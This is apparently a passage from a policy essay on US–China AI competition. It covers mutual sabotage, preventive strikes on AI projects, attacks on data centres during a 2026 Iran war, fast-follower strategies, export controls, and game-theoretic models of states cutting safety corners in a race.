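Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when the countries also face growing shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or systems that escape control. Suppose these dangers and the risk of escalation reduce the payoff from sabotage by 3. If its rival cooperates, a country now gets 7 from sabotage and 8 from cooperating. If its rival chooses sabotage, it gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperating. Each country wants to do whatever the other does, so both can cooperate safely if each expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and argue that the race to superintelligence already is one. If the reduction were greater than 4, cooperating would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

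The one-off game does not directly test MAIM, because each country chooses without knowing what the other has done. Hendrycks and his co-authors want each state to sabotage only if the other makes a bid for dominance. Good intelligence would let a state follow that rule, but a state that cannot tell whether its rival has held back is in much the same position as a player in Root's simplest game.

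### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the prediction that threats of sabotage will stop a race into three premises and gives each a probability. The scenario has the United States ahead and China behind.

China would have to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (70 percent). Wildeford and Delaney give reasons to doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, including that China could steal the leading models and that its nuclear forces would be hard to overcome. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a project that automated its research might pull so far ahead that a lead of a few months would become decisive.

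If China does expect this, it would have to delay American development by at least six months (60 percent). Delaney finds the strategic case strong but thinks Chinese institutions might struggle to take such a step unless the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, though hawks might call any compromise weakness.

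Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The same figures also give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not delay the United States by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

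On these numbers, China delays American AI by at least six months in 42 percent of cases. The United States refuses to give way in two fifths of those, or 17 percent of all cases, and these include the most dangerous confrontations.

Multiplying the 60 percent figures works whether or not the premises are "largely independent", as Delaney describes them, because each figure already assumes that the earlier premises are true. If a reader instead takes each figure as the chance of that premise on its own, correlation matters, and the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

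Moderate correlations between the premises give a smaller range. Suppose there is an even chance that a frightening demonstration of AI makes both governments take the danger seriously. If it happens, the three premises have chances of 90, 85 and 80 percent, and if it doesn't, 50, 35 and 40 percent. The averages are still 70, 60 and 60, but the chance that all three hold rises to 34 percent. The correlation could also run the other way. The attacks most likely to cause a long delay might also make Americans least willing to compromise, as Pearl Harbor did. If China's chance of causing a delay were 80 percent and the chance of American restraint 40 percent in half the cases, and these figures were swapped in the other half, the chance that all three premises hold would fall to 22 percent.

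Delaney thinks that whether governments should follow the advice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than a shared one. Someone who thinks a long pause is the only way to survive superintelligence might accept a 17 percent chance of a confrontation. The risk of war is harder to justify for those who expect AI to advance gradually and remain under control, because they would be preventing something much less dangerous.

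## When a state that is behind would attack first

If sabotage fails and the leader will not negotiate, a state that is behind can still attack the leader's AI project openly. Governments have faced a similar choice about rivals' nuclear programmes since the 1940s, and have usually decided not to attack.

Burdette and Demelash wrote the most complete study of how competition over AI might lead to such an attack. It appeared as a working paper in May 2025 and later as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask what governments would do if rapid progress towards AGI continued, without trying to predict when AGI will arrive.

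### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in the framework.

A state that is behind faces the most pressure to attack when it expects a large, fast and lasting shift in the balance of power. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, its leaders may feel they have time to catch up, but they may fear being behind for good if AI systems rapidly improve themselves and the gains quickly reach the battlefield.

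An attack also has to prevent the shift or delay it for long enough to matter. It exposes the attacker to losses, retaliation and the danger of a wider war. Both the effect and the risks depend on the method, since a cyberattack is less risky than a missile strike but may achieve less.

The last variable is how strongly leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count both war and excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict. A government that expects to fight anyway gives up less by fighting early.

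A rough formula, which is simpler than their framework, shows how the variables interact. Let L be the loss if the rival completes the shift and exploits it, v the chance that it would exploit it, e the fraction of that loss an attack would prevent, and c the cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile if

e × v × L > c.

If L is 100, v is 50 percent and e is 60 percent, the attack prevents an expected loss of 30, so it is worthwhile at a cost of 10. If it would prevent only 15 percent of the loss, the benefit falls to 7.5 and the government should hold back, even though the other three variables still favour attacking.

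Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios for preventive attack and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A government would have to expect a huge shift in the balance of power, believe it could stop that shift, accept the consequences of attacking, and distrust its rival. If each condition had an independent 30 percent chance of being true, all four would be true less than 1 percent of the time. But the conditions are not independent, because a leader who thinks AGI will transform the balance of power probably also expects a rival to exploit it.

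The second finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The leader would then be the state most likely to start a war, and a rival could provoke it by catching up.

In both cases the danger depends on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash think it is greatest if leaders expect AGI to cause "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever reaches AGI first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a RAND exercise on the American response to AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

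### Rivals' nuclear programmes

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do so when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. They also found that governments would accept serious consequences if the threat seemed serious enough.

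On these findings, an American attack on a leading Chinese project looks more likely than the reverse. The two countries fought in Korea and their interests diverge widely, so those two factors apply whichever country is ahead. The third applies only if China is the target, because only China is highly autocratic. This comparison is weak evidence, because the data set leaves out attacks on states that already had nuclear weapons, and both countries have them.

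The United States considered attacking the Soviet atomic programme while the United States was still far stronger. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly power's capacity to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a public speech that proposed starting a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned it. The Eisenhower administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954. There were doubts about whether bombing could stop the Soviet army, and many officials also thought a surprise attack would be immoral.

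Washington came closer to a limited strike on China. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop the Chinese nuclear programme or tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the following year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power and that China could rebuild within a few years of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

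In the framework's terms, American officials judged the shift too small and an attack too ineffective to justify attacking. They considered the other government reckless, which suggests that hostility alone is not enough to cause an attack.

The Soviet Union considered attacking China after the two countries fought on their border in 1969. A Soviet official asked an American diplomat how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China already had a small nuclear arsenal, and Moscow held back.

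Israel and the United States have been readier to attack programmes in the Middle East.

| Strike | Immediate result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Destroyed the reactor before it began running | Iraq started a much larger secret programme |
| Israel on Syria's al-Kibar reactor, September 2007 | Destroyed the reactor, which North Korea had helped to build | Syria cleared the site and did not rebuild or retaliate |
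| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites and killed leading scientists | Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium |

The Syrian strike was the most successful. Syria depended on foreign help and had put its effort into one building, so losing that building ended the project, as far as anyone knows. Iraq had its own scientists and a leader determined to continue. After the 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, its nuclear programme grew from a few hundred people to several thousand, and the work stopped only after Iraq lost the Gulf War ten years later. Some historians think Osirak was poorly suited to making bombs, in which case the raid may have brought an Iraqi weapon closer.

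The attacks on Iran in 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed the country for 12 days, and American aircraft dropped 14 of their heaviest bunker-penetrating bombs on two underground sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The attacks did not settle the conflict, and on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

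A leading AI country is more like Iraq in 1981 than Syria in 2007. It has thousands of experts, many sites and the money to rebuild, and an attack would give it a strong reason to rebuild in secret.

### Weaker attackers

In all these cases, the state that attacked or considered attacking was militarily stronger than its target, or at least better able to hurt it. A state that attacked because it was behind in AI would usually be weaker than its target.

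Robert Schub's *Unfair Fights* (2017) is about preventive conflict between states of unequal power when one of them has a nascent nuclear capability. Inequality matters partly because a bomb changes more for a weak state than for a strong one. North Korea's bomb, for example, reduced the United States' freedom of action far more than another British bomb would have. If nuclear weapons gave any state an even chance of winning a war, an opponent that would now win 95 percent of the time would see its chances fall by 45 percentage points, while one that would now win only 60 percent of the time would see them fall by 10. The stronger opponent therefore has more reason to attack, and its strength also reduces the losses it would suffer in an attack.

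A leader's AI project would widen the inequality between the two states instead of reducing it. The state behind might see its chance of winning a war fall from 40 to 10 percent, which gives it a strong motive to attack, but it has the weaker forces. In the nuclear cases, the state with the motive to attack also had the stronger forces. The same would probably be true of a state that already had AGI and saw a rival about to get it, since it would have a large advantage to lose and probably better weapons to defend it with. It would also know from experience what AGI could do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would be guessing. This makes Burdette and Demelash's second finding easier to understand, though it doesn't show how much more likely a state with a monopoly would be to attack.

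Weaker states sometimes strike a nuclear power's most valuable assets. In February 1991 Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, but they fell in the desert. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at bases for long-range bombers. American officials estimated that the attack hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten of them. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons.

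But Iraq was already under heavy bombing by an American-led coalition, and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than three years, so neither risked starting a war by attacking. Japan in 1941 is a better example of a weaker state that started a war because it expected its position to get worse, but its opponent had no nuclear weapons. An attack by a state that is behind in AI is therefore much more plausible as part of an existing war, perhaps over Taiwan, than as a sudden move in peacetime.

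### Reaching the leader's AI industry

Delaney lists China's more violent options in order of severity. They include hiring criminals to blow up data centres, repeatedly assassinating leading researchers, firing conventional missiles at data centres and the power grid, and using nuclear weapons. He expects China's willingness to fall sharply as severity rises.

Distance makes a conventional attack on the United States hard for China. Delaney notes that China apparently has no way to strike with long-range missiles that Washington would know were non-nuclear. American commanders would see the missiles coming and have perhaps half an hour to decide whether to wait for them to land. Smuggled drones would avoid this problem, and Ukraine's operation shows that they can work over great distances. However, that operation took about 18 months to prepare and destroyed ten aircraft, which is very different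 from disabling an industry.

The leader's commercial data centres would also act as a reserve. Suppose its most advanced project uses a quarter of the country's AI computing power. An attack that destroyed half of all the country's chips would leave twice as many as the project needed, if the government could take over chips that had been serving customers. More generally, if the project uses a fraction s of the country's computing power, the attacker has to destroy more than

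1 − s

of the total before the project has to shrink. At 10 percent, it has to destroy over 90 percent. At 80 percent, anything over 20 percent begins to slow the project. These figures make an attack look somewhat harder than it would be, because chips scattered among many sites are less useful for training one model, and moving the work would take time.

An attacker with limited forces would want to hit the one site that matters most, but might choose the wrong one. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training its best model at a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. Firing missiles at that site could start a nuclear war without delaying the project.

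Two ways of doing wider damage have serious drawbacks. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics and power lines over much of the United States and set AI back by years. They would kill few people at first, but the American government would almost certainly treat them as a nuclear attack. The other option is to destroy the factories in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is within easy range of Chinese forces. This would cut off new chips without an attack on American soil, but it would leave the chips already in American data centres intact, so it would come too late to stop a project a few months from completion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also warn that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

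The formula shows roughly how these problems affect the decision. If L stays at 100 and v at 50 percent, but an attack on a dispersed industry would prevent only 15 percent of the loss, the attack's expected benefit is 7.5. If the attacker would lose 5 by attacking and 200 in a nuclear war, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below 1.25 percent. If the attack could prevent 60 percent of the loss, that limit would rise to 12.5 percent. A leading state whose AI industry depended on a few vulnerable sites would therefore be in more danger, even if its nuclear forces were just as strong.

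### Data centres in the Iran war

Until 2026 it was unclear whether any state would bomb a commercial data centre. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began their war with Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Another drone came down near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history.

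Both sides continued to attack data centres. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have hit Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. The United States struck a data centre in Iran, and Egypt Independent reports that at least five in the region have been attacked.

Iran was probably not trying to stop anyone from building AGI. Fars, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, said that the Bahrain attack was meant to identify how such sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Fortune (2026) reports that the American armed forces run some of their work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the attacks interrupted this work. An analysis from Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may instead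 have wanted to unsettle the world economy and damage technological cooperation between the Gulf states and the United States.

The Amazon sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon gave no date for recovery. A drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars can evidently help close a very expensive building for more than six months, though some of the delay may come from the later attacks and Amazon's reluctance to install new equipment in a war zone.

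After Iran's attacks on data centres, Amazon could still move its customers to other regions, and work on leading models continued in the United States. The attacks are good evidence that individual data centres are vulnerable, but little evidence of whether an attacker could stop an industry with hundreds of sites on another continent. Iran, like the attackers of Dimona and the Russian bomber bases, was already under attack when it struck.

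Iran hit American property in the Emirates and Bahrain rather than on American territory, and the two host states suffered for it. Any small state that hosts a leading state's data centres takes on some of this risk. The Emirates have since begun to consider putting data centres underground, which might protect the chips but would not protect the power lines and cooling equipment that have to stay above ground.

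### Whether leaders would fight over a laboratory

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would take a danger like this seriously enough to go to war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". The missiles in Cuba looked like weapons, but an AI laboratory looks like an office and earns much of its money by helping people write software. A leader would have to explain to generals and the public why stopping its work justified risking their cities.

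Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence at all, which is a further reason to expect disbelief in Beijing. Such scepticism protects the leading state from attack, but it leaves the sceptical state less prepared if the sceptics are wrong.

Rendall and colleagues also present the opposing argument, that states have accepted a risk of nuclear war to avoid a dangerous shift in power. Kennedy reportedly thought the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. But the United States was the stronger side in 1962, and Kennedy still chose a naval blockade over the air strike that several advisers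 wanted. His example is better evidence that leaders will run great risks than that they will begin by bombing.

Beliefs about what is acceptable can also change quickly. In February 2026 no state had openly bombed a private data centre, and by the summer two had done so. That change came during a war, so it is a poor guide to what states would do in peacetime. But it shows that a commercial building can become a military target within days once a government connects it with its enemy's power. If a demonstration of AI disabled a country's networks, leaders who had thought of AI as a product might make the same connection.

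In the formula, such a change in belief could matter more than any new weapon. Suppose leaders become certain that the rival will exploit its lead, which raises v from 50 to 100 percent, and decide that losing their independence would be as bad as a nuclear war, which raises L from 100 to 200. The benefit of an attack that prevents only 15 percent of the loss then rises from 7.5 to 30, even though the attack is no more effective. The highest chance of nuclear war that leaders would accept rises from 1.25 to 12.5 percent.

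Clark sees a dilemma in Burdette and Demelash's findings. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, but the alternative is to say little and hope that the AI systems bring stability once they exist. The case for telling them is stronger, because governments already read company announcements and spy on laboratories. If experts stayed silent, leaders would learn about AI from people who are selling it or from half-understood intelligence reports. Leaders who learn early also have time to choose something other than an attack.

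The leader has more control over how effective an attack would be than over what other states believe. In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI work over many well-protected data centres with spare capacity, so that an attacker could not halt it by destroying one or two. Frelinger and Mueller similarly want to deter conflict by making the whole AI industry more resilient. This is a better policy for preventing open war than remaining vulnerable, as mutual sabotage requires, provided the leader builds up its defences gradually enough not to alarm a rival into attacking first.

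## Catching up, copying and depending on the leader

States that are behind in AI have mostly tried to build their own systems, copy the leader's systems or pay to use them. No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's laboratory to keep it from building AGI.

### China as a fast follower

A fast follower lets another state pay for discovery, then copies and applies the result. It saves the most by avoiding failed experiments. If the leader tries ten ways of training a model and one works, a follower that learns which one worked has to pay only for that one.

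China has good reason to economise. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings Institution researcher's testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, compares the two countries' spending. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

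Chinese laboratories have made up part of the difference through engineering. Many of their models use only some parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the computing they need. The laboratories also store parameters as less precise numbers, which makes models cheaper to run but can reduce their accuracy. DeepSeek found a cheaper way for models to handle long texts, and Z.ai adopted it, so Chinese developers benefit from one another's discoveries as well as from American ones.

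They also distil their rivals' models. Anthropic has reported large campaigns that it attributes to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide their origin. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and points to Chinese papers that American researchers recognise as original work. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain all of China's progress, but this evidence does not show how much of it copying does explain.

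Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Open release earns less than subscriptions, but it wins users abroad, and a follower gives away few secrets the leader does not already have. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) notes that both governments' AI plans now call for open models, a change of direction for the United States.

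China's most urgent effort is in chips, where Chan compares its programme to the Manhattan Project. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied almost 41 percent of those sold there in 2025. American export controls caused some of this change by keeping Nvidia's best products out. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. Both companies' chips are well behind Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds of its chips into larger systems that use more electricity. China can supply this electricity because it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

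Manufacturing is the main limit. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so they pass each wafer through older machines several times and have to discard more of the chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of such a machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

Smugglers supply some of the chips that China cannot make or legally buy. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, so either the authorities catch very little of the trade or the estimate is too high.

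China's national programmes focus on adopting AI. The "AI Plus" initiative aims to expand the use of AI in manufacturing, health care and government services, and robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion investment fund. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, although DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it.

On October 16, 2026, China also proposed limits on what others could copy from it. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would add 14 technologies to a list of banned exports and 26 to a list of restricted ones. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

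China's draft export controls would leave much of its open-weight strategy intact. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts technology that is already public and access through APIs. Foreign customers could therefore keep using a Chinese model that runs in China, which would leave them more dependent than if they had their own copy. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the draft as a routine revision that is not directed at any country.

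### Europe and smaller powers

European governments have tried to share the cost of computing. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even twice that amount would be less than a tenth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

Other states have paid for national models. In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams of companies to compete to build one. In September Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a public supercomputer. Singapore's programme took the cheaper route of adapting foreign models. In November it based the latest version of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen, after using Meta's Llama for an earlier one.

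These choices leave a state dependent on others in different ways.

| Choice | What the state controls | Who can still restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing centre | The site and who may use it | Foreign chip suppliers, when it needs new chips |
| Model trained at home | The training data and the weights | Foreign chip suppliers, when it trains a successor |
| Adapted foreign open model | Its own copy | The original developer, by withholding later versions |
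| Access to a foreign closed model | How its own offices use it | The developer or the developer's government, at once |

Training its own model gives a state the most independence, but that model may be much weaker than the alternatives. A small country that used its own model for network defence could be worse protected than one that rented an American model and accepted the risk of losing access.

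### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has shown how suddenly a leader can cut off access to its models. On June 12, 2026, only days after releasing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control order to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

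The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor software flaws, which were already public, and argued that other available models could find them too.

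The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for selected US-based organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. For foreign users, the more important change may therefore have been that the US government now had a say in who could use the strongest models.

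European officials asked for better treatment and more independence. The European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needs more technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that Europe was a trusted partner and "not a security risk" (China Daily, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026).

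Austria's government proposed that the EU consider hosting Anthropic, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). European data centres alone would not have helped, because the order applied to foreigners wherever they were. The company would have had to move beyond American jurisdiction, which the US government would presumably resist. Europe would also have struggled to supply the company because, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, it lacks large data centres and power generation. The article also reports that European experts disagreed about what to do next.

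The interruption was fairly mild, because Anthropic's older models kept working and Fable 5 was back after 19 days. Suppose a leading model is worth 10 units a year to a government, a weaker downloaded model is worth 7, and keeping it ready as a backup costs 0.5. The backup is worthwhile only if the government expects to lose access to the leading model more than 7 percent of the time, or about 26 days a year. But a hospital system that relied on the model to stop an attack in progress could suffer far more damage in one day than these averages suggest.

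The order also hurt the United States, because American customers lost the models too. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, a future government could cut off only foreigners. That would do less harm at home, so a threat to do it would be more credible.

### When following works

A follower can stay close as long as it copies quickly enough. Suppose the leader makes s months of progress each month, at today's pace. The follower makes h months of progress by itself, and each month it also copies a fraction c of the remaining gap. The gap then settles at

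G = (s − h)/c.

A wider gap gives the follower more to copy, which keeps a leader advancing at a steady pace from getting far ahead. These illustrative numbers start from a gap close to the present one.

| Situation | s | h | c | Gap settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady leader, easy copying | 1 | 0.6 | 10% | 4 months |
| Follower short of chips | 1 | 0.4 | 10% | 6 months |
| Leader keeps models closed | 1 | 0.6 | 5% | 8 months |
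| Leader works twice as fast | 2 | 0.6 | 10% | 14 months |
| All three problems | 2 | 0.4 | 5% | 32 months |

Following the leader has worked for China because knowledge spreads through papers, staff, released models and theft. A follower also benefits from learning that something is possible. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, DeepSeek could invest in them with much less risk.

Scarce computing power reduces h and limits what a follower can do with a stolen secret. Thieves may copy a model in an afternoon, but the follower may still need tens of thousands of chips to serve it to a country or run experiments. China's growing chip production should ease this shortage, though Chan expects its individual chips to remain behind Nvidia's for the foreseeable future. He thinks American controls slow China in the near term but may speed up its chip development in the longer term.

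Closed internal models reduce c. Nobody can distil a model that answers no outside questions, so the follower has to steal it or wait.

Automated research raises s, which is the most serious problem for a follower. If the leader's pace doubled once, the gap in the example would grow from four months to about 11 within a year and then level off at 14. If the pace kept doubling, the gap would never level off unless the follower's own research also sped up. Fast following is therefore a sound policy for a state that expects steady progress, but a poor one if it expects the leader to break away.

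### How knowing a rival's position changes risk-taking

A state that is behind can also try to catch up by taking less care. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model this choice for two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the state down, so

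performance = capability − safety.

The winner deploys the technology. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that harms both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a rival that deploys safely is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the two. A state's chance of winning is

e^(m × own performance) / (e^(m × own performance) + e^(m × rival's performance)),

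where m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance matters. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. The race is safest when neither state knows even its own capability. If each knows only its own, a weaker state takes less care because it is probably behind. Making both capabilities public can then reduce or increase the danger, because states compete less if they find they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness reduces the danger when m is below about 6 and increases it above that.

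In the extreme case, where even the smallest lead decides the race, and when both states' capabilities are public, a narrower gap lowers the leader's safety level. That level is the gap divided by the enmity, η, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 produces an 80 percent chance of disaster and a gap of 0.25 a 50 percent chance. At a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader chooses complete safety. The state behind chooses 1 − η times the leader's safety level, which is half of it at an enmity of 0.5 and a tenth at 0.9.

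The paper's historical cases illustrate its argument but do not test it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 and the Soviets had four. Public information would have calmed that race. In 1957, however, information sped up the space race. Sputnik showed Americans that they were close behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later. Both cases show a state speeding up, which is not quite the same as neglecting safety.

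In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness matters. This is closer to AI, since both countries' models are in use. Each state then takes less care, because it bears the full burden of its own safety but the result depends partly on its rival's choices. If both states' carelessness matters equally and neither state knows its own capability, safety falls by 25 percent at an enmity of 0.5 and by 45 percent at 0.9.

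### When a state behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race that unfolds over time. Each state's knowledge can rise through three levels, partly by luck. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's utility by e, which is always less than 1.

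A simplified version shows when the state behind gambles. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability δ. Gambling is the better choice if

e > δ/(w + δ).

With an 11 percent chance of disaster, the results are as follows.

| Chance of winning by gambling | Gambles if losing is at least this bad, where a disaster is 1 |
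|---|---|
| 39% | 0.22 |
| 19% | 0.37 |
| 4% | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.92 |

A state far behind has little to gain by gambling and usually gives up, but one that is closer and hostile enough takes the risk. If waiting gave it an even chance of winning safely, it would not gamble in any of these cases. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that when enmity is high and the follower is capable, the danger falls if the follower catches up. The leader may also take more risk while the follower is behind, to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster.

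Safer technology can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states hold back from deploying the most powerful versions of their technology when doing so carries a risk above about 20 percent. If research cuts that risk below 17 percent, both always deploy them, and disaster becomes more likely overall. A leader that shares a small safety improvement with its rival could therefore do harm, while sharing a large one would help.

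The two papers seem to disagree about close races. In the first, states cannot wait for a safer version, so a close race pushes both to cut corners on safety. In the second, states can wait, and closely matched rivals may both prefer to do so because each has a fair chance of winning later. AI companies release new models every few months, which looks more like the situation in the first paper. A government deciding whether to connect an untested AI system to its weapons has more freedom to wait.

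Neither model lets the follower copy the leader, though copying has been central to China's approach. A follower that expects to copy the leader's next advance within a few months has a reason to be patient. Blocking distillation and closing off AI models could remove that reason before the follower has fallen far enough behind to give up. This is a possible drawback of the American crackdown, though a much larger lead might give the United States more room to be careful.

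The evidence that China is already cutting corners on safety is weak. Chan cites tests by CAISI and others in which safeguards on Chinese models were easier to bypass than those on American models. A government taking a calculated risk would produce that result, but so would companies with small safety teams and tight budgets.

### What this conduct reveals about expectations

China seems to be preparing more for a long competition than for a sudden defeat. It is investing in chip factories, which take years to build, and in robots, which take even longer to spread through an economy. Neither would help much if a rival won decisively within 12 months. A government that expected such a loss would have more reason to gather its best chips and researchers into one project, but China still has dozens of developers, many of which publish their work.

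This evidence should shift an estimate only moderately. Suppose American analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing expects a decisive gap. Suppose they also think that 80 percent of governments that didn't expect such a gap would act as China has, and that 40 percent of governments that did expect one would act the same way, because they lacked chips or were hiding their real effort. By Bayes' rule, the analysts' estimate should then fall from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

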